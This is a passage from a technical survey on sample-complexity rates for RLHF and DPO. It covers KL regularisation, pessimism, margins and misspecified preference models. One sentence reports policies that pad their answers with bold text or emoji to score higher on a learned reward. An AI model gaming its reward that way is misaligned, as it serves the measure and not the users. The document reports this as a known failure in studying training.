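Pessimism helps because overestimating a reward can increase the regularised gap far more than underestimating it. Suppose π_η gives some response with probability 0.01%, and η = 10. If the learner overestimates that response's reward by 1, its weight grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 69%. The regularised gap is then 0.57. If the learner underestimates the reward by 1, the response's probability falls to almost zero and the gap is 0.00001.

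With high probability, the penalised estimate is never too high, so its error h is at most 0 for every response. The policies between π_η and the learned policy are proportional to π_η(y) · exp(tη h(y)), with t running from 0 to 1. As t grows, probability moves away from the responses with the largest errors, so the average of h² falls from its highest value at t = 0, where the responses come from π_η. The data therefore only have to cover π_η, and the sample complexity has the same form as before, with D² now averaged over responses from π_η.

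This result is compatible with the construction by Huang and colleagues in which no value of η makes DPO work. DPO relies only on the KL penalty, whereas this method also lowers the reward estimates. The two results also measure different gaps.

### The lower bound

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also proves that some problems require a number of samples of order

C · min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N,

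where C is the largest ratio of π_η to π_ref. The proof adapts the two-response argument. There are S prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy gives one of them with probability 1/C. That rare response has a higher reward, by about log(C − 1)/η, which offsets its rarity, so π_η gives both responses about half the time. On each prompt, its reward is also either raised or lowered by a small amount Δ.

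About n/(SC) samples per prompt contain the rare response, so no method can reliably tell a raised reward from a lowered one when Δ is around √(SC/n). In the unregularised problem, a wrong guess increases the gap on that prompt by about Δ. In the regularised problem, it increases the gap by about ηΔ² if ηΔ is small, and by about Δ otherwise. The gap is therefore at least of order min(ηSC/n, √(SC/n)), and log N is proportional to S.

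The upper and lower bounds use different coverage coefficients, D² and C, and neither is always smaller. For example, if three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the third is very rare under the reference policy, C can be arbitrarily large. D² averaged over π_η still stays below 12, because data on the first two responses determine the reward of the third. Such easy cases don't contradict the lower bound, which only guarantees that hard ones exist.

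An appendix extends both results to Bradley-Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and the coverage coefficient excludes errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. The sample complexity is again of order η/ε times a single-policy coefficient, and the lower bound still contains ηC/ε for small ε. In simulations with two responses and numeric scores, the regularised gap fell at close to the predicted 1/n rate.

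### When the fast rate sets in

The minimum in the lower bound suggests that the fast rate disappears when regularisation is weak. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out where this happens for a problem with S prompts (contexts) and A possible responses (actions), in which data on one response reveal nothing about another. Up to logarithms, the minimax regularised gap is

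- ηSAC/n when η is below √(n/(SAC)), and
- √(SAC/n) when η is above it.

If SAC = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the switch comes at η = 100. At η = 10 the gap is of order 0.001, and in the weakly regularised regime it is of order 0.01. For a fixed η, the switch comes at n = η²SAC. At η = 10, the gap therefore shrinks like 1/√n for roughly the first 10,000 samples and like 1/n after that.

A slightly modified version of the 2025 pessimistic method achieves both rates without any change between regimes, and Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. Their theorem assumes that the learner observes a noisy numeric score for each response rather than comparisons. As with PEPO's bound, the factor A makes the result uninformative for whole language-model responses.

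That factor is surprising, because without regularisation the minimax gap is of order √(SC/n), with no A. The difference comes from ties. Suppose the reference policy gives A responses equally often and a third of them tie for best. An unregularised learner needs to find only one of these, and a policy that always gives it has C = A. The regularised target spreads its probability over all the best responses, so its C is about 3. With one prompt, both formulas give a gap of order √(A/n).

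### Penalties that need no coverage condition

KL is one member of a family of penalties of the form E[f(π/π_ref)], where the reference policy generates the response. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues shows that if f is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere, then a sample complexity of order

η · log N / (α ε)

is enough, with neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. A lower bound of the same order matches it, and both results carry over to comparisons. The chi-squared penalty qualifies with α = 1, and so does the mixture of chi-squared and KL in χPO, since adding the KL term only increases the curvature.

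KL is not strongly convex in this sense, because its function f(z) = z log z has second derivative 1/z, which approaches zero as the ratio z = π/π_ref grows. Under KL, a small increase in a response's estimated reward raises its probability at a rate of up to η · π(y), which can be much larger than η · π_ref(y). Under a strongly convex penalty, the rate is at most η · π_ref(y)/α, so errors on responses that are rare under the reference policy have little effect. The regularised gap is then at most (η/α) · E[h²], where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses, which is where the data are.

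Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with each image as a prompt and the ten digits as possible responses. They compared a uniform reference policy with one that put half of its probability on the digit 0 and spread the rest evenly. The choice of reference policy made a considerable difference under KL regularisation until the sample was large, but under chi-squared regularisation the difference vanished at moderate sample sizes.

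Poor coverage now limits the target itself. At η = 20 and a reward range of 1, for instance, the chi-squared limit on π/π_ref keeps a response with a reference probability of 0.01% at or below about 0.2%, however good it is. The learner can find this target easily because it puts little probability on poorly covered responses.

Some methods use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives. The function that defines this divergence is not strongly convex either. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that a pessimistic learner with observed scores needs on the order of ηC²SA/ε samples. Their lower bound is of order ηSA/ε, so how the number of samples must depend on C is still open. They also prove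 that, for two responses, the slow rate returns when regularisation is weak.

### Greedy sampling

Constructing pessimistic estimates takes a lot of compute for large models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can skip this step and still get a 1/n rate from comparisons. "Greedy" means that the learner uses the maximum likelihood reward without adjustment. The policy is still random, because the learner puts that reward into the formula for π_η.

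If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy of this form never makes a response more than e^η times as likely as under the reference policy, so all-policy coverage holds automatically. A comparison involves two responses, so the bound contains the square of this factor. With both responses from the reference policy, the learner needs

n ≥ 6η · e^(2η+1) · log(N/δ) / ε,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor in front of log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 at η = 1 and about 80 billion at η = 10.

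The number of samples this method needs inevitably grows exponentially with η. In the earlier example, overestimating one response's reward by 1 multiplied its weight by e^η. A greedy learner therefore needs data on every response whose reference probability is above roughly e^(−η), and a response near that threshold appears about once in e^η samples. For a general reward range R, the exponent contains ηR instead of η.

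Wu and colleagues also prove a 1/n rate when no reward function explains the preferences, with a factor that grows like e^(8η). Their experiments used six possible responses, η = 1 and mostly new comparisons collected during training. Greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that add an exploration bonus. The exponential factor is harmless at η = 1, so the experiments provide little evidence about weaker regularisation.

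The same trade-off appears when a problem has several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves 1/n rates for a method that learns the value of each action at each step. The rates include a factor that is exponential in η without pessimism and polynomial in η with it. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes similar results for H steps. Without pessimism the factor is e^(ηH(H+1)), and with pessimism the method needs about ηH⁷SAC/ε observed transitions. With H = 5 and η = 1, e^(ηH(H+1)) is about 10 trillion, while H⁷ is about 78,000.

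### Converting back to true reward

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues rules out a performance gap that shrinks faster than √(d/n) on every problem. The fast rates don't contradict it, because a policy can have a regularised gap of zero and still lose reward. Let π′ be any policy to compete with. No policy has a higher regularised value than π_η, so V_η(π′) ≤ V_η(π) + Regularised gap(π). Writing out both values and dropping the learner's own KL term gives

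V(π′) − V(π) ≤ Regularised gap(π) + (1/η) · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence of π′ is at most log C, where C is its coverage coefficient. The regularised optimum can therefore lose up to log(C)/η in true reward.

The loss can get fairly close to this limit. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of 10%, so C = 10, and every other response is worse by 0.21. At η = 10, π_η gives the best response 48% of the time and loses 0.11, about half the limit of 0.23. If the best response were ahead by 1 instead, the loss would be about 0.0004, so a large loss requires a fairly small margin.

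The next table returns to the example with SAC = 100 and n = 1,000,000, taking C = 10 and SA = 10.

| η | Order of the regularised gap | Most that π_η can lose in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0023 |

To guarantee that π_η loses at most ε, one needs η of about log(C)/ε. Putting that into the fast sample complexity, ηSAC/ε, gives

SAC · log(C) / ε²,

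which is the slow rate again. For ε = 0.01, η has to be about 230, and the learner needs about 2.3 million samples, ignoring constants. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* resolves the apparent conflict the same way, since its guarantee concerns only the regularised objective.

For the chi-squared penalty, the corresponding loss is up to about C/(2η), because the penalty on π′ grows like C instead of log C. Reducing this loss to ε requires η of order C/ε. Substituting this η into the sample complexity η · log N/ε gives C · log N/ε², which includes the coverage coefficient that was missing from the fast rate.

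Even at a fixed η, the learned policy's expected reward approaches the target's more slowly than the regularised gap shrinks, at a rate of only 1/√n for any one dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true reward difference is 0.1, and η = 10. An error of 0.02 in the estimated difference moves the policy's expected reward up or down by about 0.004, but the regularised gap is only 0.0004 because the change in the KL penalty offsets most of the change in reward. With 100 times as much data, the error is ten times smaller, so the reward is off by about 0.0004 and the regularised gap is about 0.000004.

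### Which target matters in deployment

Which gap matters depends on whether the developer considers the penalty part of the goal. If the rewards capture what users want and the penalty is only there to keep training stable, the performance gap is the relevant measure. In the first row of the table, a second million samples would lower the regularised gap by about 0.0005, while the regularised target could be as much as 0.23 below the best policy. Weakening the penalty could then help far more than adding data.

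The penalty can also represent goals that the rewards leave out. A developer may want varied answers, or want to preserve skills that the comparisons don't test. The reward may also be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind won't fix. Zhao and colleagues (2024) mention policies that fill their answers with bold text or emoji to score higher on a learned reward. In these cases the regularised gap is a sensible measure, and the 1/n rate is a real improvement.

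That interpretation treats 1/η as the reward a policy must gain to justify each additional unit of KL divergence, which is 0.1 when η = 10. If 1/η reflects what the developer values, there is no reason for it to depend on the size of the dataset. But developers often choose η by training with several values and keeping the model whose answers people or other models prefer. If that procedure leads them to weaken the penalty as they collect more comparisons, they are in effect pursuing true reward, and the n^(−1/2) rate applies.

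## Can clear preferences make the gap vanish exponentially fast?

The 1/n rate came from changing the target, but a learner can also get a faster rate on the ordinary performance gap if the best response has a clearly higher reward than the next best. This difference in reward is called the margin. In the worst-case problem behind the n^(−1/2) bound, the margin shrinks as n grows, but the margin between two given answers doesn't shrink when people label more pairs.

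### Two responses with a fixed margin

Let p be the probability that the better of two responses wins a comparison. If the learner picks the response that won more of n comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of picking the worse one to

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

A margin of 0.1 gives p = 0.525. The table compares this case with the worst case at each n.

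| Comparisons | Bound on the chance of a mistake | Actual chance | Expected gap at margin 0.1 | Expected gap at the worst margin for that n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.057 | 0.0057 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000003 | 0.0034 |

With 100 comparisons, the fixed margin hardly helps. Exponential decay becomes visible only once there are enough comparisons to detect the margin, and the number needed grows with 1/margin². Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes 1,850 extra comparisons at a margin of 0.1 and about 184,000 at a margin of 0.01.

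### An exponential rate for linear rewards

Chen and Tan extended this to linear rewards with many prompts and responses in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (AAAI-26). They assume that each prompt has a single best response and that the learner knows a cap L on the size of any reward. Their algorithm, RL-LOW (Reinforcement Learning with Locally Optimal Weights), has five steps.

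1. For each pair that people compared, compute the share of comparisons that each response won. Clip these shares to the range that the reward cap allows, which is 12% to 88% for L = 1.
2. Turn each share b into an estimated reward difference, log(b/(1 − b)). This inverts the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Take any two responses to the same prompt, whether or not people compared them. Write the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs. Among all weights w that work, choose those that minimise the sum of w²/N, where N is each compared pair's share of the data.
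4. Combine the estimates from step 2 using these weights.
5. For each prompt, pick a response whose estimated difference from every other response is at least zero. Chen and Tan prove that there always is one.

The sum in step 3 is a proxy for the variance of the combined estimate. For example, suppose there are three responses A, B and C, each with its own feature. If 20% of the comparisons are between A and B, 40% between A and C, and 40% between B and C, the direct estimate of A's advantage over B has a variance factor of 1/0.2 = 5. The indirect estimate through C adds two estimates, so its factor is 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5. RL-LOW weights the direct and indirect estimates equally, which lowers the factor to 2.5.

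The smallest possible value of this sum equals the square of the coverage factor that Zhu and colleagues use, applied to the difference in features between two responses. Chen and Tan combine it with the margins into a single measure of hardness. If y* is the best response to prompt x, and Δ(x, y) is the amount by which y is worse, then

H = max ‖φ(x, y*) − φ(x, y)‖²_Σ⁻¹ / Δ(x, y)²,

where the maximum runs over all prompts and all responses other than the best. If A is the best response in the example and B is worse by 0.1, that pair contributes 2.5/0.01 = 250. Chen and Tan prove that, for all sufficiently large n,

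expected gap ≤ exp(−n/(c · H)),

where c depends only on L. The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. For smaller n they have a separate bound of order n^(−1/2), which holds at every sample size.

Because H is a maximum over all responses, the data must cover bad responses as well as the best one. In the four-response problem where the greedy policy never improves, the coverage factor of the difference between y₄ and y₁ is √n, so H is at least n and n/H is at most 1.

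The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues has no exponential guarantee. Its bound holds with probability 1 − δ, for a δ fixed in advance. An expected gap of exp(−n/H) would require a δ about that small, but H is unknown.

Chen and Tan also extend RL-LOW to protect labellers' privacy by adding noise to the win shares. The noise doesn't change the order of the exponent when n is large.

### The matching lower bound

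The lower bound again uses two problems that produce similar data. Chen and Tan start from a problem in which one alternative y is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other, as measured by its contribution to H. They then change the weights θ so that y beats y* by Δ instead of losing by Δ. The hardest of these changes to detect has a divergence of order n/H. So once n is large, no method can keep the sum of its expected gaps on the two problems below exp(−n/(c′ · H)). The second problem's hardness is between H and 8H, so it isn't much harder than the first.

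So no method can improve the exponent from n/H to, say, n/H^0.9 on every problem. But the constants c and c′ are inside the exponent, so a difference between them can greatly widen the gap between the bounds. If the constants differed by a factor of ten, one bound could be e^(−2), or 0.14, while the other was e^(−20), or two in a billion.

The longer preprint, *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), adds a simulation with two prompts, ten responses per prompt and five features. Pessimistic maximum likelihood did better for small n, and RL-LOW did better from about n = 150. The exponential rate probably doesn't explain RL-LOW's early advantage. The margin was 0.05, and the squared coverage factor averages 5, the number of features, over the compared pairs. If the top two responses are typical, H is about 2,000, and the standard error of their estimated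 difference at n = 150 is about 0.37, seven times the margin. The pessimistic method may simply have been too cautious on evenly spread data.

### Regret at temperature zero

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses margins to explain why ordinary RLHF works so well without pessimism. Kang argues that the 1/n guarantees look slow because they measure how well the learner recovers a whole randomised policy. If the developer only needs the best response, the relevant measure is the performance gap of the greedy policy, which always gives the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Kang calls this gap temperature-zero regret. It suits systems that generate several answers and use the reward model to choose one, but most chatbots sample their answers from the policy.

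The theorem requires realisability, a compact class of candidate rewards, and a uniform margin. Compactness roughly means that, for any chosen accuracy, a finite number of candidates can approximate all of them. A uniform margin means that, under every candidate reward, the best response to almost every prompt scores higher than any other response by at least the same fixed amount. The proof has four steps.

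1. If two candidates differ by less than half the margin everywhere, they have the same best responses.
2. By compactness, a finite set of candidates comes that close to all the others. There are then only finitely many distinct rules for picking responses, so any rule that loses reward loses at least some fixed amount.
3. By compactness again, every candidate with a losing rule would fit an infinite dataset worse than the true reward does, by at least some g > 0 in average log-loss.
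4. The chance that noise in n comparisons hides a difference of g falls exponentially with n.

With comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the result is

expected gap ≤ 2 · Δ_max · N · exp(−cn), where c = g² / (128 · (log 2 + 2B)²).

Here Δ_max is the largest possible loss on a prompt, B caps the size of the rewards once they are centred at zero for each prompt, and N is the number of candidates needed to approximate the class to within g/32. This bound holds for every n, unlike Chen and Tan's.

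The proof shows that g is positive but not how large it is, though we can calculate it in a simple case. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the learner knows that one is better by 0.1 but not which one. Then g is about 0.0025 and c is about 8 × 10^(−8). The bound doesn't drop below 0.1, the largest gap possible in this problem, until n reaches about 18 million. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote has at most a 0.2% chance of a mistake after 10,000 sampled pairs, even though half of those pairs contain the same response twice. Kang's exponent is so much smaller because g is proportional to the square of the margin and c to the square of g, which makes c proportional to the fourth power of the margin.

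The uniform margin is also a very strong assumption. The first step of the proof shows that a small change in the reward can never change the best response. So if it is possible to move gradually between any two candidates without leaving the class, all candidates have the same best responses, and there is nothing left to learn. The usual linear class, with all weight vectors up to some length, fails the condition because moving from weights that favour A to weights that favour B passes through a tie. A neural network with continuously adjustable parameters also fails unless all its settings agree on the best response. Chen and Tan avoid this problem by requiring a margin only in the true problem.

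Kang's simulation had six responses per prompt, a uniform reference policy and a reward with 25 parameters. The program generated random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which happened on the 47th try. The smallest margin in that problem was 0.27 and the average was 1.9. At the average margin, the best response beats the next best 87% of the time. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class violates the uniform-margin condition, since it includes a reward under which all responses tie.

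Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, an exponential curve fitted the gap, averaged over 200 runs, better than a 1/n curve did, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a log scale. The exponential curve had an advantage because it had two adjustable parameters and the 1/n curve had only one. According to the fitted curve, the gap was already about 0.0001 at n = 100, so most of the improvement came before the range compared.

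### Between no margin and a fixed margin

A more realistic assumption allows some prompts to have near-ties but limits how many. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a parameter α between 0 and 1. For any alternative to the best response, they consider the prompts on which the best response beats it with a probability of at most ½ + t. The share of such prompts must be no more than

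a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)).

At α = 0, this allows any number of near-ties. At α = ½, the share is proportional to t, as happens when win probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. As α approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

Let E² be the mean squared error of the fitted reward, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the gap of the greedy policy is at most a constant times

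(E²)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

The argument splits mistakes by whether they lose more reward than a threshold η. A mistake that loses at most η can only happen on a prompt whose margin is at most η, and the condition limits the share of such prompts. A mistake that loses more than η requires an error of more than η in the fitted reward, which happens on a share of at most about E²/η² of the prompts. Luo and colleagues assume that each of these larger mistakes could lose the whole reward range, then choose η to balance the two terms.

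That assumption makes the bound looser than necessary. The reward lost to a mistake never exceeds the combined errors on the two responses, so mistakes with large losses contribute at most about E²/η. Rebalancing the terms gives an exponent of 1/(2 − α). The difference is clearest for linear rewards, where E² is of order d/n. With α = 0, the published exponent gives a gap of order (d/n)^(1/3), while the new one gives the familiar √(d/n).

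For a neural network of suitable width and depth, Luo and colleagues show that E² shrinks at least as fast as n^(−β/(d + 2β)), up to logarithms. Here β is the smoothness of the true reward (roughly, how many derivatives it has), and d is the dimension of the network's input. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve the bound when β = 2 and d = 20, ignoring logarithms.

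| α | With the published exponent, 1/(3 − 2α) | With the exponent 1/(2 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^36, or 69 billion times | 2^24, or 17 million times |
| ½ | 2^24, or 17 million times | 2^18, or 262,000 times |
| approaching 1 | 2^12, or 4,096 times | 2^12, or 4,096 times |

Clear preferences help a lot here, but even the best case is far slower than the linear rate, where halving the gap takes at most four times the data. Luo and colleagues prove only upper bounds, so the true rate for neural networks could be much faster. Their theorem also requires a fixed set of possible responses with enough comparisons to link them all, which makes it hard to apply to whole answers from a language model.

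Their experiment tested noisy labels rather than small margins. They trained networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons and, for 10% to 80% of them, replaced the win probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. The gap grew as they corrupted more of the data, which shows that ambiguous labels make learning harder. But the true rewards stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test how the rate depends on α.

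### What happens when margins are spread out

Even as α approaches 1, Luo and colleagues' bound doesn't become exponential, because it uses only the average squared error, which doesn't rule out occasional large errors. In the linear case, large errors are rarer than the bound allows, because the error on each prompt is roughly normal for large n.

In a simple example, each prompt has two responses, and the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the estimated difference has a standard error of s on every prompt, the learner makes mistakes mainly where the margin is below about s. The share of such prompts is proportional to s, and each mistake lowers the reward by about s, so the expected gap is proportional to s². Its exact value is s²/8.

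| Standard error s | Expected gap with spread-out margins | Expected gap if every prompt has the worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000125 | 0.0017 |

For a linear reward, s² shrinks like 1/n, and so does the gap. This is the rate for true reward, with no KL penalty. An exponential rate would require that no prompts have margins near zero.

### How large are the margins in human data?

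The theory depends on the margin between the best and the next-best response to the same prompt. Preference datasets show how often people find two sampled responses hard to tell apart, but they don't measure that margin, because people only compare a few sampled responses.

Ties are common when labellers can report them. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counts them in 29.4% of a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. In UltraFeedback, whose scores come from a language model, 17.0% of pairs have identical scores. But labellers for *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, were told to choose "tie" only when responses were indistinguishable in quality, and they chose it just 4.9% of the time. Their agreement rate was only 67.0%, so a low tie rate doesn't mean preferences are clear. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*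 (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two of them both picked a side, they usually picked the same one.

People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though the latter figure comes from only 29 comparisons and is compatible with coin flips. If every choice were an independent draw with the same win probability, 68.0% agreement would imply a win probability of 80%, or a reward difference of about 1.4.

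In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured win rates between pairs of models. Among 34 pairs in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 definite judgments each, the median win rate of the better model was 82%, but for six pairs it was 60% or less. In a dataset of code comparisons, 41% of pairs were that close. These win rates are averages over many prompts, so they don't measure the margin between two responses. For example, two models can each win half the time even if every comparison has a clear winner.

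Some evidence also suggests clearer preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, reports high agreement between labellers, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement). But the most common labels in its multilingual part are close to a tie. Labellers also rated the strength of each preference, but these ratings are hard to convert into margins. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the ratings against held-out labellers' judgments. It found them relevant but did not establish that the steps on the scale are equal or that they correspond to probabilities.

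A win rate near 50% can come from two groups with strong, opposite preferences rather than from a small difference in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements to people wanting different lengths or formats, or having different views on when a model should refuse.

The margins also depend on how the pairs are assembled. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that when data is built by selecting from N sampled responses, the margins in the reward implied by the data grow linearly with N. Larger margins in a dataset can therefore reflect its design rather than clearer opinions about the same two answers.

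The data suggest that sampled responses often differ clearly but that near-ties are common, and probably even more common among the best responses. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the top two is 1.1 for two samples, 0.54 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred. Many possible answers differ only by a comma or a synonym. A fixed margin on every prompt is therefore implausible for language, and the spread-out case is a better guide.

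### Do margins explain why RLHF works?

Clear preferences probably make RLHF easier than the worst case, but the exponential rate explains little of RLHF's success. In a linear model with 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, the squared coverage factor averages 4,096 over the compared pairs. If it equals 4,096 for every alternative, every margin must be above about 0.29 for n/H to exceed 1. The exponential bound is uninformative until n is much larger than H, so a large improvement from a modest dataset needs another explanation, such as good coverage or shared features that leave fewer directions to learn.

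Getting a near-tie wrong adds almost nothing to the performance gap. A developer who can accept a gap of 0.01 doesn't need the learner to resolve near-ties of that size, only to avoid larger mistakes.

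## What happens to the rates when the preference model is wrong?

Every rate so far assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward. If either assumption fails, part of the performance gap can remain no matter how many comparisons people make.

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B by a reward difference of 2, and the other 40% prefer B by 6. Averaged over people, B is better by 1.2. But the first group already picks its preferred response 88% of the time, and the second group's stronger preference can only raise that rate to 99.8%, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.12, and a greedy learner picks A. If the goal is the average reward across people, the performance gap approaches 1.2 as n grows.

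### Groups that disagree

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal this mistake, because the data would look the same if everyone preferred A by 0.12. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the different types of labeller, and that the learner needs rankings of at least three responses.

With three responses, there may be no reward function that fits the average choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the classic example. One person ranks the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate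 for every pair.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports that AI judges' choices form such cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't refute the Bradley-Terry model, since noise also produces cycles. If three answers are equally good and each pair is judged by a coin flip, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

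*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. It requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Language models violated this condition more than sampling noise could explain, for every model and dataset tested (p < 0.01). This matters most for datasets labelled by language models, such as UltraFeedback. For human labellers, the disagreements and reversals described earlier could come from near-ties or from groups with different tastes.

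### A reward class that is too small

The preference model may be correct while the learner's reward or policy class is too small. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues compare two-stage RLHF with DPO in this case. They use a linear reward with d_R features and a log-linear policy with d_P features, so the log-probability of each response is linear in the features, apart from a normalising constant. Their bounds on the performance gap have three parts. The table omits constants and coverage factors.

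| Source of the gap | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of comparisons | √(d_R/n) | η · d_P/n |
| KL penalty | up to KL(best policy ‖ π_ref)/η | up to KL(best policy ‖ π_ref)/η |
| True reward not linear | 2ε_app | the smaller of 2ε_app and KL(π_lin ‖ π_η)/η |

Here ε_app is the largest error that the best linear reward makes on any response, and π_lin is the best log-linear policy under the regularised criterion. The RLHF rate depends on the reward dimension d_R, and the DPO rate depends on the policy dimension d_P. The DPO theorem requires policy features that can express everything the reward features can, so d_P is usually at least as large as d_R.

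DPO's 1/n term bounds the regularised gap, where two-stage methods can also have a 1/n rate, so the term doesn't by itself show that DPO is faster than RLHF. When the gap is measured in true reward, the best η is of order √(n/d_P), and DPO's rate slows to √(d_P/n).

For RLHF, the last row doesn't shrink with n. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid this, because η of order √n would make KL(π_lin ‖ π_η)/η vanish. That works only if the KL divergence stays bounded as η grows, and it often won't. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's on one prompt and 0.5 lower on another, equally common prompt, but every policy in the class must give A equally often on both. For large η, π_lin always gives A. Its divergence from π_η is then about η/2 on the second prompt, or η/4 on average, so the term stays near 0.25, which is exactly the average reward lost by always giving A.

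The term 2ε_app is also too small when coverage is poor, because poor coverage magnifies approximation errors as well as statistical ones. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and their true rewards are 0.01, 0 and 0.1. A linear reward with a weight of 0.1 is within 0.01 of the truth for all three, so 2ε_app is 0.02. If people compare only the first two responses, the first wins slightly more often and the learner infers a weight of −0.1. It then picks the first response, whose true reward is 0.09 lower than the third's, however large n is.

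### RLHF or DPO?

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO's result depends on how often people compare each pair of responses. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the starting policy gives them equally often. The policy class has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making either of the first two more likely makes the other less likely. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, DPO ranked the second response last, although it has the highest reward.

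More data in the same proportions would not help. DPO raises θ to match the 50 comparisons that the first response tends to win, and raising θ makes the second response less likely. The table shows each method's result with unlimited comparisons at η = 1.

| Policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.00 |
| DPO, pairs compared in the ratio 5 : 5 : 50 | 0.90 |
| DPO, pairs compared equally often | 1.17 |
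| Two-stage RLHF with a separate reward for each response | 1.42 |
| Regularised optimum, outside the class | 1.58 |

RLHF does better because it first learns all three rewards correctly, whatever the proportions, and then looks for the best policy in the class.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out the general pattern for unlimited data, judging both methods by regularised value.

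| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the regularised optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class is too small | RLHF at least as good | either can win |

When only the reward class is too small, RLHF loses information in its first stage, where it fits a reward model, while DPO fits the policy directly to the observed choices. When the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same reward differences, the two methods perform equally well. If one class is larger than the other, either method can perform better, depending on the problem.

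InstructGPT's developers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that the reward class is typically the smaller one for language models. But Shi and colleagues point out that the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to produce them. At equal size, the policy is therefore more likely to fail to represent the function it needs.

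They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF beat an online version of DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. DPO won when they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. DPO also won with both restrictions, which they attribute to the weak reward model. Each result comes from three runs with one small model.

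### A sparse reward

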